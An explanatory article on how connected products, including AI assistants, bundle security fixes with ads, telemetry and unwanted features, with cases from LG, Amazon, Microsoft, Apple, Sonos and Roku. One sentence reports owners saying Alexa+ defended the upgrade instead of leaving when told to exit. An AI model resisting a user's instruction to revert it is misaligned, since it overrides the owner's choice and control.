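# Security fixes bundled with unwanted changes in connected AI products

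## What updates change in a connected AI product

A connected product is one whose maker can keep changing its software after the sale. Most new televisions, speakers, cars and phones work this way. The product downloads and installs over-the-air updates, which are new software sent through its network connection. Some updates close security holes or fix dangerous faults. Others add advertisements, data collection, new fees or an AI assistant that nobody in the household asked for. Makers often bundle these changes, meaning they put both kinds in one package, so an owner who wants the fixes has to accept the rest.

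LG televisions are a small, well-documented example of an update bringing an unwanted change. In December 2025 an update to webOS, the operating system on LG's sets, put a tile for Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot on the home screen, next to apps such as Netflix and YouTube. Owners could hide the tile but not delete it. A Reddit post showing it drew more than 35,000 upvotes, according to Tom's Hardware's *LG TV users baffled by unremovable Microsoft Copilot installation*. In January 2025 LG had advertised access to Copilot as a feature of that year's new models. But according to MobileSyrup's *LG walks back unremovable Microsoft Copilot on TVs* (2025), owners reported the tile on sets from 2022 and 2023, when buyers had no reason to expect Copilot.

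The tile was a shortcut that opened Microsoft's website in the television's ordinary web browser, although many of the first reports called it an app. LG described it as a "shortcut icon" and "not an application-based service embedded in the TV", in a statement that Tom's Guide's *LG smart TVs just got an AI 'upgrade' that's impossible to remove* carried in full. TweakTown's *Microsoft's Copilot AI is automatically installed on LG TVs* independently confirmed that the tile only opens a browser. Tom's Hardware's *LG responds swiftly to user backlash* explained that the update did not add a Copilot program running inside webOS, and that the shortcut had no more access to the operating system than a web page whose address the owner had typed in. The claim that the microphone stays off until the owner agrees to switch it on comes from LG itself.

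In the same 19 December statement, LG promised to let owners delete the shortcut. It gave no date but later changed the software to allow this, according to *Microsoft to end Copilot support on LG, Samsung smart TVs* (Keys, 2026). Until then, the only sure way to avoid the tile was to keep the television off the internet, which also meant no streaming and no security fixes. As TweakTown pointed out, LG generally doesn't publish release notes for routine webOS updates, so owners deciding whether to stay offline had little information about what else an update contained.

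### The layers of a connected AI product

The tile was a change to the software stored in the television. A product with an AI assistant usually has at least six layers that somebody can change. Following one spoken question through a smart speaker shows where they are.

The speaker's firmware, the software stored in the device itself, runs the microphone and detects the wake word. It then records the question and sends the recording to the maker's servers, computers in a data centre that the maker runs or rents. A program there turns the speech into text. A content filter, often a small separate model or a set of rules, checks the text for requests the assistant should not answer. The servers then put the system prompt in front of the question. This prompt is a page or more of standing instructions, in ordinary language, covering the assistant's name, how it should talk and what it should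 refuse. The combined text goes into the AI model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the huge set of numbers that training produced. A second filter may check the answer before the servers turn it into speech and send it back. The sixth layer, the companion app, runs on the owner's phone and handles setup and settings.

Some products run a small model on the device, in which case new weights arrive much as firmware does. With the more common arrangement, where the model sits in a data centre, the owner's position is roughly this:

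| Layer | Who can change it | Can the owner see the change? | Can the owner stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The maker | Usually a version number, sometimes release notes | Sometimes, by postponing the update or staying offline |
| Companion app | The maker, through an app store | Yes, as a new version in the store | For a while, by turning off app updates, until the old version stops working |
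| Maker's servers | The maker, and any other company whose service the product relies on | Only through its effects | No, short of disconnecting |
| Model weights | The maker, or the AI company that supplies the model | Only through its effects, unless the company announces it | No, unless the company keeps the old model on offer |
| System prompt | The maker | Rarely, except through its effects | No, though some products let owners add preferences of their own |
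| Content filters | The maker or the model's supplier | Only when the assistant refuses something or starts to allow it | No |

Owners have the most say over the first two layers, but even there they have little. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1670* (2023), which sets rules for phones and tablets, starts from the premise that owners find it impossible or extremely difficult to replace the operating system their maker chose. They can often delay an update, however. In August 2026 LG began sending webOS 26, a 1.9-gigabyte update, to its 2025 OLED televisions. It added a children's mode, a rebuilt search and an improved recommendation system called AI Concierge, but removed support for 360-degree virtual-reality video, as Spider's Web's *To już dziś. Nowy webOS na starszych telewizorach* (2026) reported. ChannelNews' *LG Begins webOS 26 Rollout For Older TVs* warned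 that some of the tools enthusiasts use to calibrate the picture may also stop working. LG allows no rollback to the earlier version, so owners could postpone the update but not undo it.

The companion app can also deliver firmware to the device, so it isn't necessarily safer just because anyone can delete it. According to Amazon's *Update the Software on Echo Auto*, the owner's phone downloads updates for Echo Auto, a device that brings Amazon's assistant Alexa into a car, and they install the next time the phone connects over Bluetooth.

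Owners can't decline a change made on the servers, because they have nothing to install. Copilot is leaving LG's televisions this way. In late October 2026, the sets displayed a notice that Microsoft had decided to "end support for Copilot functionality on all TVs", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft is killing Copilot on all smart TVs after backlash*, with the shutdown expected before the end of the year. Owners chose neither LG's addition of the Copilot tile nor Microsoft's shutdown of the service behind it.

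It is sometimes hard to tell from the outside which layer has changed. Amazon disabled the spoken commands for the audio-input socket on four older Echo speakers, sold from 2018 onwards (Keverenge, 2026, *Amazon is taking away this Alexa feature from Echo speakers*). The socket and the control in the Alexa app still work. Amazon's only comment was that very few customers used the commands, which does not explain why it had to remove them. It could have made the change in the speakers' firmware or on its own servers, and a user saying "play from line in" would get the same result either way.

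An AI product adds weights, a system prompt and filters to the parts found in older connected products, and these are the hardest for an owner to observe. A maker can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and every smart speaker that uses it may talk differently at the next question. Replacing the weights takes far more work and can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. A maker that rents its model from an AI company may have little choice about replacing them, because the supplier can retire the old weights.

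### Four kinds of change

The layer tells an engineer where a change happens. For an owner deciding whether to accept it, the purpose matters more, and by purpose there are four kinds:

- A **security fix** closes a flaw that an attacker could exploit.
- A **safety fix** stops the product from causing harm without any attacker, such as overheating or giving dangerous advice.
- A **functionality update** changes what the product does and is not needed to fix a flaw.
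- A **commercial change** earns the maker money from products already sold, through advertisements, data collection, new fees or the blocking of rival supplies.

European rules for phones and tablets already sort updates by purpose. The European Commission's *Do Android update requirements cover only minor versions* distinguishes security updates, corrective updates (for bugs, errors and malfunctions) and functionality updates. Changes that make money have no category of their own, so an advertisement would presumably count as a new functionality. The corrective category also fits AI safety awkwardly, because an assistant that recommends twice the safe dose of a medicine may have no faulty code to correct. According to Sorena's summary, *Security updates vs functionality updates*, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also separates security updates from functionality updates, so that owners need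 not install new functions to stay secure.

One change can belong to two kinds. A patch for a bug that lets an electric heater run past its temperature limit is a safety fix if the bug can occur by itself, a security fix if a stranger can trigger it over the internet, and both if both are true. Overlaps that involve money are more contentious. TechRadar's *If Amazon wants to kill Alexa+ stone dead* quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, telling investors that advertising in Alexa+, the company's newer AI assistant, could serve "to help people find discovery, and also as a lever to drive revenue". By that description, a sponsored suggestion is both a functionality update and a commercial change. Some owners may find the suggestions useful and others may find them intrusive, and both groups could be describing the change accurately.

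It is hard to base a rule on an update's purpose, because the maker knows why it made a change but the owner mostly has to guess. If the law or public opinion lets owners refuse commercial changes but not fixes, the maker has a reason to call as many changes as it can fixes.

### Automatic, compulsory and bundled updates

Complaints about updates often confuse three things that can occur separately. An automatic update installs without the owner doing anything. A compulsory update is one the owner cannot refuse or undo and still use the product normally. A bundled update combines a fix with other changes, and the owner cannot install only part of it.

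A single security patch that installs overnight is automatic but not bundled, and it isn't compulsory if the owner can turn such updates off. An update that installs only when the owner presses a button isn't automatic, but it may still bundle a security fix with changes the owner doesn't want. The loss of the Echo commands was compulsory, whether or not other changes came with it.

Amazon updates its devices automatically whenever they are online. It says updates to its smart home devices "usually improve performance, add new features, and fix security issues". A release that does all three bundles security fixes with other changes, unless the owner can choose which parts to install.

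The upgrade to Alexa+ was automatic but, by design, not compulsory. In January 2026 Amazon began upgrading members of Prime, its subscription programme, from the original Alexa. They could not opt out beforehand, but they could go back by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+", as TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members* reported. Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* explains that the original Alexa returns with Follow-Up Mode turned on, so owners who don't want it have to switch it off. Some owners on Reddit said that the exit command failed, or that the assistant defended the upgrade instead of leaving, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*. These scattered reports don't show how common the failure was, but for anyone affected, the upgrade became compulsory, at least temporarily.

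The owners TechRadar quoted had different objections. One was bothered by "the non-consent", a complaint about automatic installation that asking first would resolve. Another did not want "an assistant with attitude" and would presumably have disliked the new manner just as much even if the company had asked first, so that owner needs a way to keep the old assistant.

### An invented speaker

The real cases are messy, and makers seldom disclose everything in a release. A made-up one is easier to reason about. Imagine a household speaker with an AI assistant. The product, its maker and the release are all invented. One night the maker sends out a single release with four changes:

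- **(A)** It closes a flaw that lets a stranger take over the speaker remotely.
- **(B)** It stops the assistant from giving dangerous medicine doses.
- **(C)** It changes the assistant's voice and manner.
- **(D)** It adds sponsored answers.

A is a security fix, and most of it would go into the firmware. B is both a safety fix and a behaviour fix, a change meant to stop an AI model from acting in a harmful or unintended way. The maker could implement it in the weights, the system prompt or a content filter. C is a functionality update, probably divided between the program that produces the voice and the prompt or weights that set the manner. D is a commercial change and would be made mainly on the servers.

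Both C and D are plausible. Complaints about Alexa+ included the style of its new voices and the number of advertisements. In October 2025 Amazon introduced a sponsored tile that appears beside the ordinary results when somebody asks an Echo Show, its speaker with a screen, for something like comedy films (*Alexa+ tests entertainment content discovery through conversational AI*, 2025). The following April it opened the format to more advertisers, including those selling or renting single titles (*Prime Video Sponsored Tiles ads now available*, 2026). By June an owner could see an advertisement for pizza and complete the order by talking to the assistant (*Order a pizza or buy concert tickets*, 2026). The invented speaker goes one step beyond the sponsored tile by putting paid content in the answer itself.

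The four changes are easy to separate on paper, but may not be in the product. If the maker retrained the model once and that produced both the safer answers about medicine and the new manner, then B and C are in the same set of weights, and it is far from clear that anyone can provide one without the other.

Households will also want different things from the release. A parent might welcome A and B and not mind C. A blind owner who has used the old voice every day for years might mind C more than the advertising. Someone who never asks the assistant about medicine may see no use in B, although a visiting relative might ask. Declining A also puts other people at risk, because a stranger who takes over an unpatched speaker can use it to attack their machines.

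Which of the four changes may the owner decline, while keeping the others and a speaker that still works?

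## How updates are packaged and what separating fixes costs

Whether the owner of the invented speaker can take change A without C and D depends mostly on choices its maker makes before releasing the update. Suppose A fixes a flaw that a researcher reported. The speaker's network code accepts messages longer than the memory reserved for them, so a stranger can overwrite neighbouring memory and run their own program. An engineer fixes this by adding a length check, perhaps five lines of code, which is unrelated to the assistant's voice or to advertising.

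### From five lines of code to an update

Most software companies keep a main line of code that collects everyone's finished work. If the speaker's maker builds its releases from the main line, the five-line fix ships with everything else there, including C and D. The maker can instead use a release branch, a copy of the code as it stood in the version owners already have. The engineer then adds only the length check to that copy. Keeping a fix separate takes the least work at this stage.

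Next, a build system turns the code into a file the speaker can run, and testers try that file on every model the maker still supports. A full round of testing costs about the same for five changed lines as for five thousand. A manager who is already paying for a round will be tempted to include every change that is ready.

The maker then signs the file by using a secret key to compute a number that depends on every byte of the package. The speaker checks that number before it installs anything. Signing keeps out forged updates, but it also prevents owners from installing only part of the bundle. If an owner removed the sponsored answers from the package, the signature would no longer match and the speaker would reject the update.

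Makers usually send the package to a small share of speakers first, so that a bad release doesn't break all of them at once. Each speaker downloads the package, often writes it to a spare area of storage, and restarts into the new version. Makers often ship new features switched off and turn them on from their servers weeks later, so D could arrive in June and start showing advertisements in September.

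Finally, the maker may block rollback. One method uses a counter in the speaker's chip that only goes up, so the speaker can't install any version with a lower number. Apple uses its own servers, which must give fresh approval for the exact version an iPhone is about to install. Hall (2026), in *Apple stops signing iOS 26.5.1 after critical security fix release*, reported that Apple had withdrawn approval for iOS 26.5 and 26.5.1, so phones on newer software could no longer return to them. Blocking rollback prevents a thief or an attacker from putting a known hole back into a patched phone by installing an old version. But the block applies to the whole version, so an owner who installed a bundle to get the fix can't undo the other changes.

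### Four ways to package a fix

Many cheap connected products use whole-image firmware, in which each update replaces all the software on the device. The maker always knows exactly what software a device on version 12 contains, and recovery from a failed update is simple. But the owner can only install all of version 12 or stay on version 11.

A cumulative update may change only some files, but it also includes all the earlier changes, so somebody who has ignored updates for a year needs only the latest one. But an unwanted change from March is also in April's package and every later one, so skipping a month only postpones the change.

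With modular components, the maker divides the software into parts it can replace one at a time, such as the web browser or the code that decodes video. It can then fix the browser without changing the rest of the system. This only works if the parts communicate in the same way from version to version, and makers have to plan for that years in advance. A module update can also add features, so the owner benefits only if the maker keeps fixes separate from new features.

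The last arrangement is to maintain separate version branches. For example, version 11 keeps receiving fixes while version 12 gets both the fixes and new features. The maker has to backport fixes, which means rewriting them to work on an older version. Some backports take minutes because the faulty lines are the same in both versions, but others take weeks. If engineers rewrote the network code for version 12, its patch won't work on version 11, and someone has to work out whether the older code has the same flaw and how to fix it.

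### What choice costs in testing

Suppose the maker lets owners accept or decline ten changes individually. Each change is either present or absent, so the number of possible configurations is

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^10 = 1,024.

If testing one configuration takes a night, testing all of them takes nearly three years. Offering a fix-only track alongside a full track leaves only two configurations, the old features with the fixes and the new features with the fixes, so testing takes two nights.

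The figure of 1,024 is a worst case. Most faults that come from mixing changes involve two of them, and six tests are enough to try every pair of the ten changes in every combination of on and off. The first test leaves out all ten changes, so it covers every pair with both changes off. Each change is then included in three of the other five tests, with a different three for each change. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests from five, so every change gets its own set. Any two sets overlap, because two separate sets of three would need six tests, so at least one test includes both changes. Since the sets also differ, one test includes the first change without the second, and another includes the second without the first. Six tests can still miss a fault that needs three changes at once. They also don't help the support desk, which has to work out which of the 1,024 possible combinations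 is on a caller's speaker if customers can choose changes freely.

Letting users choose individual changes multiplies the number of possible configurations, which is a strong argument against offering that choice. It is a weak argument against a single fix-only track, which leaves only two configurations of a product at any one time. The European Union's separation rule requires separate security updates only where that is "technically feasible", and providing two configurations plainly is.

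Separating fixes gets harder over a product's lifetime. If the maker releases a new version every year and supplies each with fixes for five years, it soon has five versions to maintain at once. A flaw in code they all share needs up to five patches, and with twelve speaker models that means up to sixty builds to test. The maker can reduce this work by ending support for each version sooner, but then an owner who declined the advertisements can keep getting fixes without them for only a year or two.

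Some fixes also depend on new code. If the speaker's old way of handling passwords is insecure, the fix may be a new sign-in system built for version 12, and a backport would have to include much of version 12. The calculation also leaves out the work of keeping the servers compatible with speakers on both tracks. It applies only if the fix is a separate piece of code, which may not be the case when the maker corrects a behaviour by retraining an AI model.

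### Windows: from single patches to rollups

For years, Windows 7 owners could look through the individual patches Microsoft offered, install some and hide the others.

Owners had reason to be selective about updates in 2015 and 2016, when Microsoft was offering a free upgrade to Windows 10. Microsoft used Windows Update, which also supplied security patches, to deliver a program advertising the upgrade. In February 2016 it made the upgrade itself a "recommended" update, which many PCs fetched automatically. But because the patches were separate, an owner who learned the advertising program's update number could hide it and still install every security fix. Microsoft reissued the program several times, so careful owners had to keep checking for it. Microsoft kept releasing related updates after the free offer ended in July 2016. gHacks' *Microsoft Security Bulletins October 2016* (2016) lists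 one of them, KB2952664, a "compatibility update for upgrading Windows", among that October's releases.

In August 2016, Microsoft (2016) announced that from October, Windows 7 and 8.1 would get a Monthly Rollup, a cumulative package of security and reliability fixes, instead of individual patches. The company's reason was "fragmentation", meaning that different PCs had different sets of patches. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Moves Windows 7, 8.1 to Monthly Update Model*, Microsoft said that these differences complicated testing and caused dependency errors, where one patch fails because another is missing.

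Microsoft's *October 11, 2016 — KB3192391 (Security-only update)* (2016) covers seven parts of Windows, including the registry and drivers. If Microsoft had released a separate patch for each part, PCs could have ended the month with any of 2^7 = 128 combinations of patches installed, which supports Microsoft's case for bundling the fixes.

At the same time, Microsoft introduced a second kind of package, the "security-only" update, starting with KB3192391. Each one held a single month's security patches and nothing else. This is the fix-only track from the calculation above, and Microsoft supplied it every month for one of the most widely used pieces of software in the world.

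Ordinary owners were unlikely to find the security-only update, though. Microsoft published the rollup on Windows Update but offered the security-only version only through its tools for company administrators and the Update Catalog, a website that still required Internet Explorer at the time of the announcement. The company described this version as a way for enterprises to keep downloads small. A household could use it, but someone had to know it existed and download it manually every month.

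The security-only package was also not cumulative, unlike the rollup. After a year, a PC on the rollup could be in one of 13 states, depending on which of the twelve packages it had installed last, if any. On the security-only track an administrator could skip any month, so 2^12 = 4,096 states were possible. Microsoft could have avoided this by making the security-only package cumulative too. In practice, the old freedom to choose individual patches may have mattered less than these totals suggest. Microsoft's *Changes to Software Updates on Down Level Operating Systems for ConfigMgr Admins* (2016) says most organisations had been installing all the security patches anyway, to meet compliance requirements.

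Some owners wanted to avoid telemetry, the data that Windows sends to Microsoft about the PC and its use. One week after the first rollup, Microsoft's *October 18, 2016 — KB3192403 (Preview of Monthly Rollup)* (2016) listed a change to telemetry uploads among its quality improvements, near fixes for daylight saving time and printer connections. Under the old system, an owner could have looked for a separate patch and hidden it.

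### The security-only update of July 2019

For almost three years, owners who objected to the bundled changes relied on the security-only track to avoid them. Then, in July 2019, an anonymous reader warned the Windows advice site AskWoody that the latest package, KB4507456, contained more than security fixes. AskWoody's *Microsoft surreptitiously adds telemetry functionality to July 2019 Win7 Security-only patch* (2019) cited as evidence both Microsoft's catalogue, which listed the package as a replacement for KB2952664, the upgrade update from 2016, and file details containing the words "telemetry" and "appraiser".

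Microsoft's July 2019 security-only update for Windows 7 included the Compatibility Appraiser, which checks whether a PC can move to Windows 10. BetaNews' *Microsoft sneaks telemetry into Windows 7 via security update* (2019) says that this tool hardly belonged in a security-only update. Microsoft did not list it among the update's key changes. Microsoft's *July 9, 2019—KB4507456 (Security-only update)* (2019) does say that the update "includes quality improvements", although the title calls it security-only, and describes protection against a variant of Spectre, a processor flaw.

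Microsoft's own file lists leave little doubt that the Appraiser was in the package, but it is less clear what it sent from any particular PC. A commenter on AskWoody noted that the monthly rollups had included a separate telemetry program since October 2016 and the Appraiser since September 2018, while the security-only update included the Appraiser but not the other program. Owners who downloaded their patches by hand therefore still got less telemetry software than everybody else. Replacing the Appraiser might have been a legitimate fix if it had a security flaw of its own, but Microsoft did not list one. Windows 7 was six months from the end of its support, and Microsoft had an obvious interest in knowing which PCs could move to a newer version of Windows.

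A fix-only track depends on the maker being honest about what it puts there. Microsoft was technically able to separate fixes from other changes in this case, since it had been doing so every month. Owners found out about the Appraiser only because a few enthusiasts read file lists.

### Windows 10 after its support ended

Windows 10 owners never had the choice that Windows 7 owners lost, because Windows 10 updates were cumulative. Microsoft's *Cumulative update for Windows 10 Version 1607 and Windows Server 2016* (2016) states that the package contains all previously released fixes. Microsoft introduced a security-only track for ordinary owners when it ended regular support on 14 October 2025. Owners who enrol in the Extended Security Updates programme receive critical and important security fixes but no "feature improvements or product enhancements".

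The programme was due to close to consumers in October 2026. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft extends Windows 10 ESU through October 2027* (2026) reported that Microsoft edited its support page on 25 June 2026 to extend the programme by a year, to 12 October 2027. Owners can still join, and those already enrolled don't need to do anything. Microsoft said people needed "more time and flexibility to find the best PC for their needs", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*. Around 400 million PCs in use can't officially run Windows 11 because they lack the required security chip or processor. For their owners, the programme is the only official source of fixes unless they buy another computer.

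The conditions depend on where the owner lives. In most of the world, according to Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*, an owner can enrol free by syncing the PC's settings to Microsoft, redeem 1,000 points from its rewards scheme, or pay $30 once. The European version of the page omits the first two options. Europeans who stay signed in to the PC with a Microsoft account pay nothing, but the updates stop within 60 days if they stop signing in. Those who prefer a local account, which exists only on the PC, pay the $30 but still have to sign in to a Microsoft account to make the purchase. One enrolment covers up to ten PCs in either region.

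Europeans got the better terms after pressure from Euroconsumers, an alliance of consumer organisations. The group argued in a letter, quoted in Pureinfotech's *Windows 10 ESU free option still requires a Microsoft account in Europe*, that linking essential security updates to the use of Microsoft's other services might break the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest technology platforms.

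Microsoft has completely separated the fixes in this programme from new features, but users need an account to get them. An American who wants only the patches, and wants to keep the PC's settings on the PC, must pay $30 or use the service that produces the points. The price is probably a poor guide to what the fixes cost to make. Before the extension, a second year was available only to businesses, at $122 per device according to TweakTown's *Microsoft quietly extends Windows 10 security updates to 2027*. Microsoft now offers consumers that same year for $30 or for free.

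### Apple: small fixes and old versions

Apple has two ways to deliver a fix without new features. The first is a very small update to the newest software, which Apple calls a Background Security Improvement. These updates cover parts such as the Safari browser, the WebKit code that displays web pages, and other system libraries, according to Help Net Security's *Apple starts issuing lightweight security updates between software releases*. An owner can switch them off and wait for the next regular update. The owner can also remove one after installing it, which returns the phone to the ordinary version underneath, as SecurityWeek explained. Apple usually blocks this kind of rollback.

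Apple released its first Background Security Improvement on 17 March 2026 to repair a single WebKit flaw, CVE-2026-20643, which a malicious web page could exploit. It was still the only entry in Apple's *Background Security Improvements by date* that August. Apple still normally delivered security fixes in larger updates, whose contents vary. According to Apple's *About iOS 26 Updates*, iOS 26.5.2 contains only security fixes, while iOS 26.6 also contains bug fixes and changes to the phone's search index that prepare it for iOS 27. Owners who didn't want iOS 27 had to install those changes to get the security fixes in iOS 26.6.

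A Background Security Improvement also helps only people who already run the current version. The second way is the backport, a fix for owners who stay on last year's iOS. Apple's practice on backports has changed back and forth.

Some iPhone owners disliked Liquid Glass, the redesigned interface in iOS 26, and so had a reason to stay on iOS 18. In December 2025 Apple fixed two WebKit flaws that attackers may already have been using, and released the fixes for both versions. But owners reported that phones able to run iOS 26 were not offered iOS 18.7.3, the update with the iOS 18 fixes. The Apple journalist Jason Snell wrote in *Apple is forcing iPhones to update to iOS 26* that these owners had to choose between ignoring a security update and moving to a system they weren't ready for. He did not know whether this was a policy or a mistake.

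Apple seems to have a policy, or at least a habit, of ending fixes for the previous year's system on newer iPhones. A participant in the forum thread *Is Apple trying to nudge me off of iOS 18* worked out that this had happened late in 2023 and again late in 2024. According to heise online's *iOS 26 Mandatory for Newer iPhones*, Apple had once openly allowed owners to stay on iOS 14, but ended that arrangement in January. The article also said that Mac owners could still get fixes for the older macOS 15 on every supported machine.

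DarkSword is a set of attack tools that could silently take over an iPhone when it visited an infected website. MacRumors' *Apple to Issue Rare iOS 18 Software Update for DarkSword Exploit* (2026) reports that Google found several groups had used it against people in Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Ukraine, and that somebody posted it publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2026. About a quarter of iPhone users were still on iOS 18 in February, according to MacTrast's *Apple Issues Rare iOS 18 Security Update to Block DarkSword Exploit* (2026). On 1 April, Apple briefly opened the latest iOS 18 update to phones that could run iOS 26.

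| Date | Release | iPhones that could install it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | iOS 18.7.3 | Only those unable to run iOS 26 |
| 24 March 2026 | iOS 18.7.7 | Only those unable to run iOS 26 |
| 1 April 2026 | iOS 18.7.7 | Models from the XR and XS to the 16e |
| 22 April 2026 | iOS 18.7.8 | Newer models still included |
| 11 May 2026 | iOS 18.7.9 | XS, XS Max and XR only |
| 17 August 2026 | iOS 18.7.10 | XS, XS Max and XR only |

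The dates and models from March onwards come from Apple's security notes for each release. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026) states that the fixes for DarkSword "first shipped in 2025", so Apple had protected phones on the newest system months earlier. The same document lists a backported fix for CVE-2026-20643, which Apple had fixed on iOS 26 a week before with its first Background Security Improvement, a tiny removable add-on rather than a larger package like iOS 18.7.7.

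Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.9 and iPadOS 18.7.9* (2026) shows that by 11 May newer iPhones were again excluded from iOS 18 security updates. An owner who had kept iOS 18 on an iPhone 15 had official fixes for about six weeks.

The cycle began again when iOS 27 came out on 14 September 2026. Phones that checked for updates showed iOS 26.7 as the default and iOS 27 as an option at the bottom of the screen. MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 26.7 With Security Fixes* (2026) reported that the default had no new features. In late October, iOS 26.7.2 closed 134 flaws, and Funaki (2026), in *iOS26.7.2アップデート内容と不具合を解説、134件の脆弱性を修正*, found no new or altered features in it either. iPhone24's *iOS 27.2 släppt, äldre iPhone får säkerhetsrättning* (2026) reported that iOS 26.7.2 was available for the iPhone 11 and later, all of which can run iOS 27. The version of iOS 27 released alongside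 it closed about 160 flaws. Owners can't tell from these totals whether any of the roughly 26 extra flaws remain open on the older system, because new code has flaws that old code never had.

Apple released another fix-only update, iOS 26.7.3, on 9 November, according to MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 27.2.1 With Bug Fixes* (2026). These releases do not yet prove a change of policy, because in earlier years Apple also supplied both versions through the autumn and stopped towards the end of the year.

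### Android: patch levels and modules

Google publishes Android's security fixes in regular bulletins and prepares them for several versions of Android at once, so much of the backporting happens before a phone maker gets involved. Each phone displays a dated patch level. A phone with the level 5 November should have every applicable fix that Google published up to that bulletin. The bulletins normally use two dates, the 1st and the 5th of the month. The earlier level covers Android's own code, and the later one adds fixes for the core of the system and for parts from chip makers, so a manufacturer can ship the first batch while it works on the second.

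The manufacturer still has to merge the fixes into its own version of Android, test the result on each model and send it out. It can also add any other changes it likes to the update. An owner can look up which fixes a patch level should include, but the patch level does not show whether the same update added a new assistant or new advertisements.

Since Android 10, released in 2019, Google has also been able to update some parts of the system, called modules, separately through the same service that delivers apps. These include the code that plays media files and the code that looks up internet addresses, both frequent targets for attackers. Google can fix a module without waiting for the phone maker's next release or changing the phone maker's own features. However, code specific to the phone's chips still needs an update from the phone maker, and Google can use module updates to change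 functions as well as repair them.

### The makers' case for one current version

Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the software before and after to find the flaw, then look for devices that still have it. Every branch that gets its backport late is exposed in the meantime. On 28 September 2026, Apple fixed a flaw in CoreGraphics, which draws images on the screen, on phones with iOS 26. MacRumors' *iOS 26.7.1 Fixes Vulnerability Used in Targeted Attacks* (2026) reported that Apple believed somebody had used the flaw against a small number of people. Apple did not fix what appears to be the same flaw on the iPhone XS and XR until 26 October, four weeks later. If every device ran one version, the maker could protect them all on the same day.

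Old branches may also lack protection that no single patch provides. When Apple made the iOS 18 fixes available to newer phones, it still urged their owners to move to iOS 26 for "our most advanced protections". That advice is partly marketing, but new versions of an operating system often restructure the code so that a whole family of attacks stops working. Moving such a change to the old version could amount to rebuilding the new one. Separating fixes also costs money. Microsoft listed less complexity, fewer updates and faster installation as the benefits of its rollups for administrators, and each of those saves money for the maker as well as the customer.

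These are good reasons to keep the number of versions small, but they are less convincing as reasons to withhold a fix that already exists. Several of Snell's readers found that an iPhone able to run iOS 26 could still install iOS 18.7.3 if its owner joined Apple's public testing programme, so Apple had evidently built that release for newer phones too. In March, Apple offered iOS 18.7.7 to the newer models only eight days after offering it to the old ones. The security researcher Patrick Wardle argued, in comments reported in heise online's *DarkSword*, that critical fixes should be standard for older versions if protecting users matters. Releasing fixes quickly in a single version also protects only the people who install it, and for months a large share of iPhone users, for whatever reason, did not.

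Apple and Microsoft are also among the richest companies in the world. A speaker maker with thirty employees may have one test bench and nobody who remembers how last year's network code works. For such a firm, running a second update track could delay the fix for every owner. It could still add the five-line patch to the version owners already have, send it out at once, and leave the new voice and the sponsored answers for a later release. Owners who declined that release would need the next fix as a backport, and the maker could tell them in advance how many years of backports it can provide.

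## How makers get owners to accept unwanted changes

Owners can often postpone an update or never install it. A maker that wants a change on every product therefore has to penalize owners who refuse it or deliver it without giving them a choice. Makers of speakers, televisions, printers and games consoles have used both methods. Some owners who refused a change stopped getting security fixes, while others lost something else.

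### New terms as the price of updates

In August 2017, Sonos, which makes wireless speakers, asked existing owners to accept a new privacy statement because it was about to add voice control through assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. Owners could refuse to send some data, such as records of their activity, but not what Sonos called "functional data". According to Neowin's *Sonos tells existing users*, this included email and IP addresses, account logins, Wi-Fi network information and error reports.

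Anyone who rejected the statement would get no more software updates. A Sonos spokesperson told the news site ZDNet that these owners had to accept that "over time their product may cease to function". Consumerist's *Sonos Holds Software Updates Hostage If You Don’t Sign New Privacy Agreement* (2017) pointed out that Sonos did not specify which functions they might lose.

Part of Sonos's defence was reasonable. A speaker can't pass a spoken request to Alexa without sending some data to Amazon, and Sonos said it had disclosed such sharing before, though in less detail. Sonos (2017) also promised in the privacy statement not to sell the data. But owners who didn't want voice control still had to hand over the functional data to get the next patch. Sonos delivered fixes and features together, so owners who refused lost both. Joe Jerome, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a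 digital rights group, expected more makers to do the same. He told ZDNet that this would be unfair unless basic functions kept working for people who refused.

Sonos later clarified that it would not shut down or intentionally "brick" anyone's speakers (make them useless). But a speaker without updates works only as long as the software around it stays compatible, and for a few owners it soon didn't. The Register's *Rejecting Sonos' private data slurp basically bricks bloke's boombox* described a reader called Dave, who refused the terms and then found that he couldn't use his three Sonos devices. The phone app had updated, automatically for some owners, and no longer worked properly with the old firmware. Sonos said it knew of three such customers and had not intended this. It planned an app update to prevent the mismatch and was prepared to give Dave a full refund, but did not extend that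 offer to everyone who had refused. It still required owners to accept the new terms to get updates. Dave said he might have accepted them if Sonos hadn't forced them on him.

Roku, whose software runs its own streaming players and televisions from brands such as Hisense and TCL, went further in February 2024. It began notifying users of new "dispute resolution terms", and the on-screen notice had only one button, marked "agree". Consumer Reports' *Why Is Roku Disabling TVs?* described a Roku television in the organisation's own laboratory that wouldn't show the menu until someone pressed that button. Roku's soundbars and home security products stopped working too. Consumer Reports put the number of affected US users at about 80 million.

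Roku's users had already agreed to arbitration, a private procedure that replaces going to court. The new terms added several stages to it, apparently to discourage lawyers from filing thousands of individual claims at once. To opt out, owners had to press "agree" and then mail a letter that had to reach Roku's general counsel within 30 days. Roku would not tell Consumer Reports why it required a letter. It said only that it updates its terms from time to time, as many companies do, and takes steps to inform customers.

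Consumer Reports did not mention any security fix that depended on the new terms. Roku blocked use of the television itself, which put more immediate pressure on owners than Sonos had, because a Sonos speaker kept playing for a while. Most households probably accepted the terms when somebody wanted to watch something. On 6 March, Android Authority's *Roku angers users by disabling TVs and devices* (2024) told readers that if their Roku still worked, they had most likely already agreed.

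### Updates withheld from a whole system

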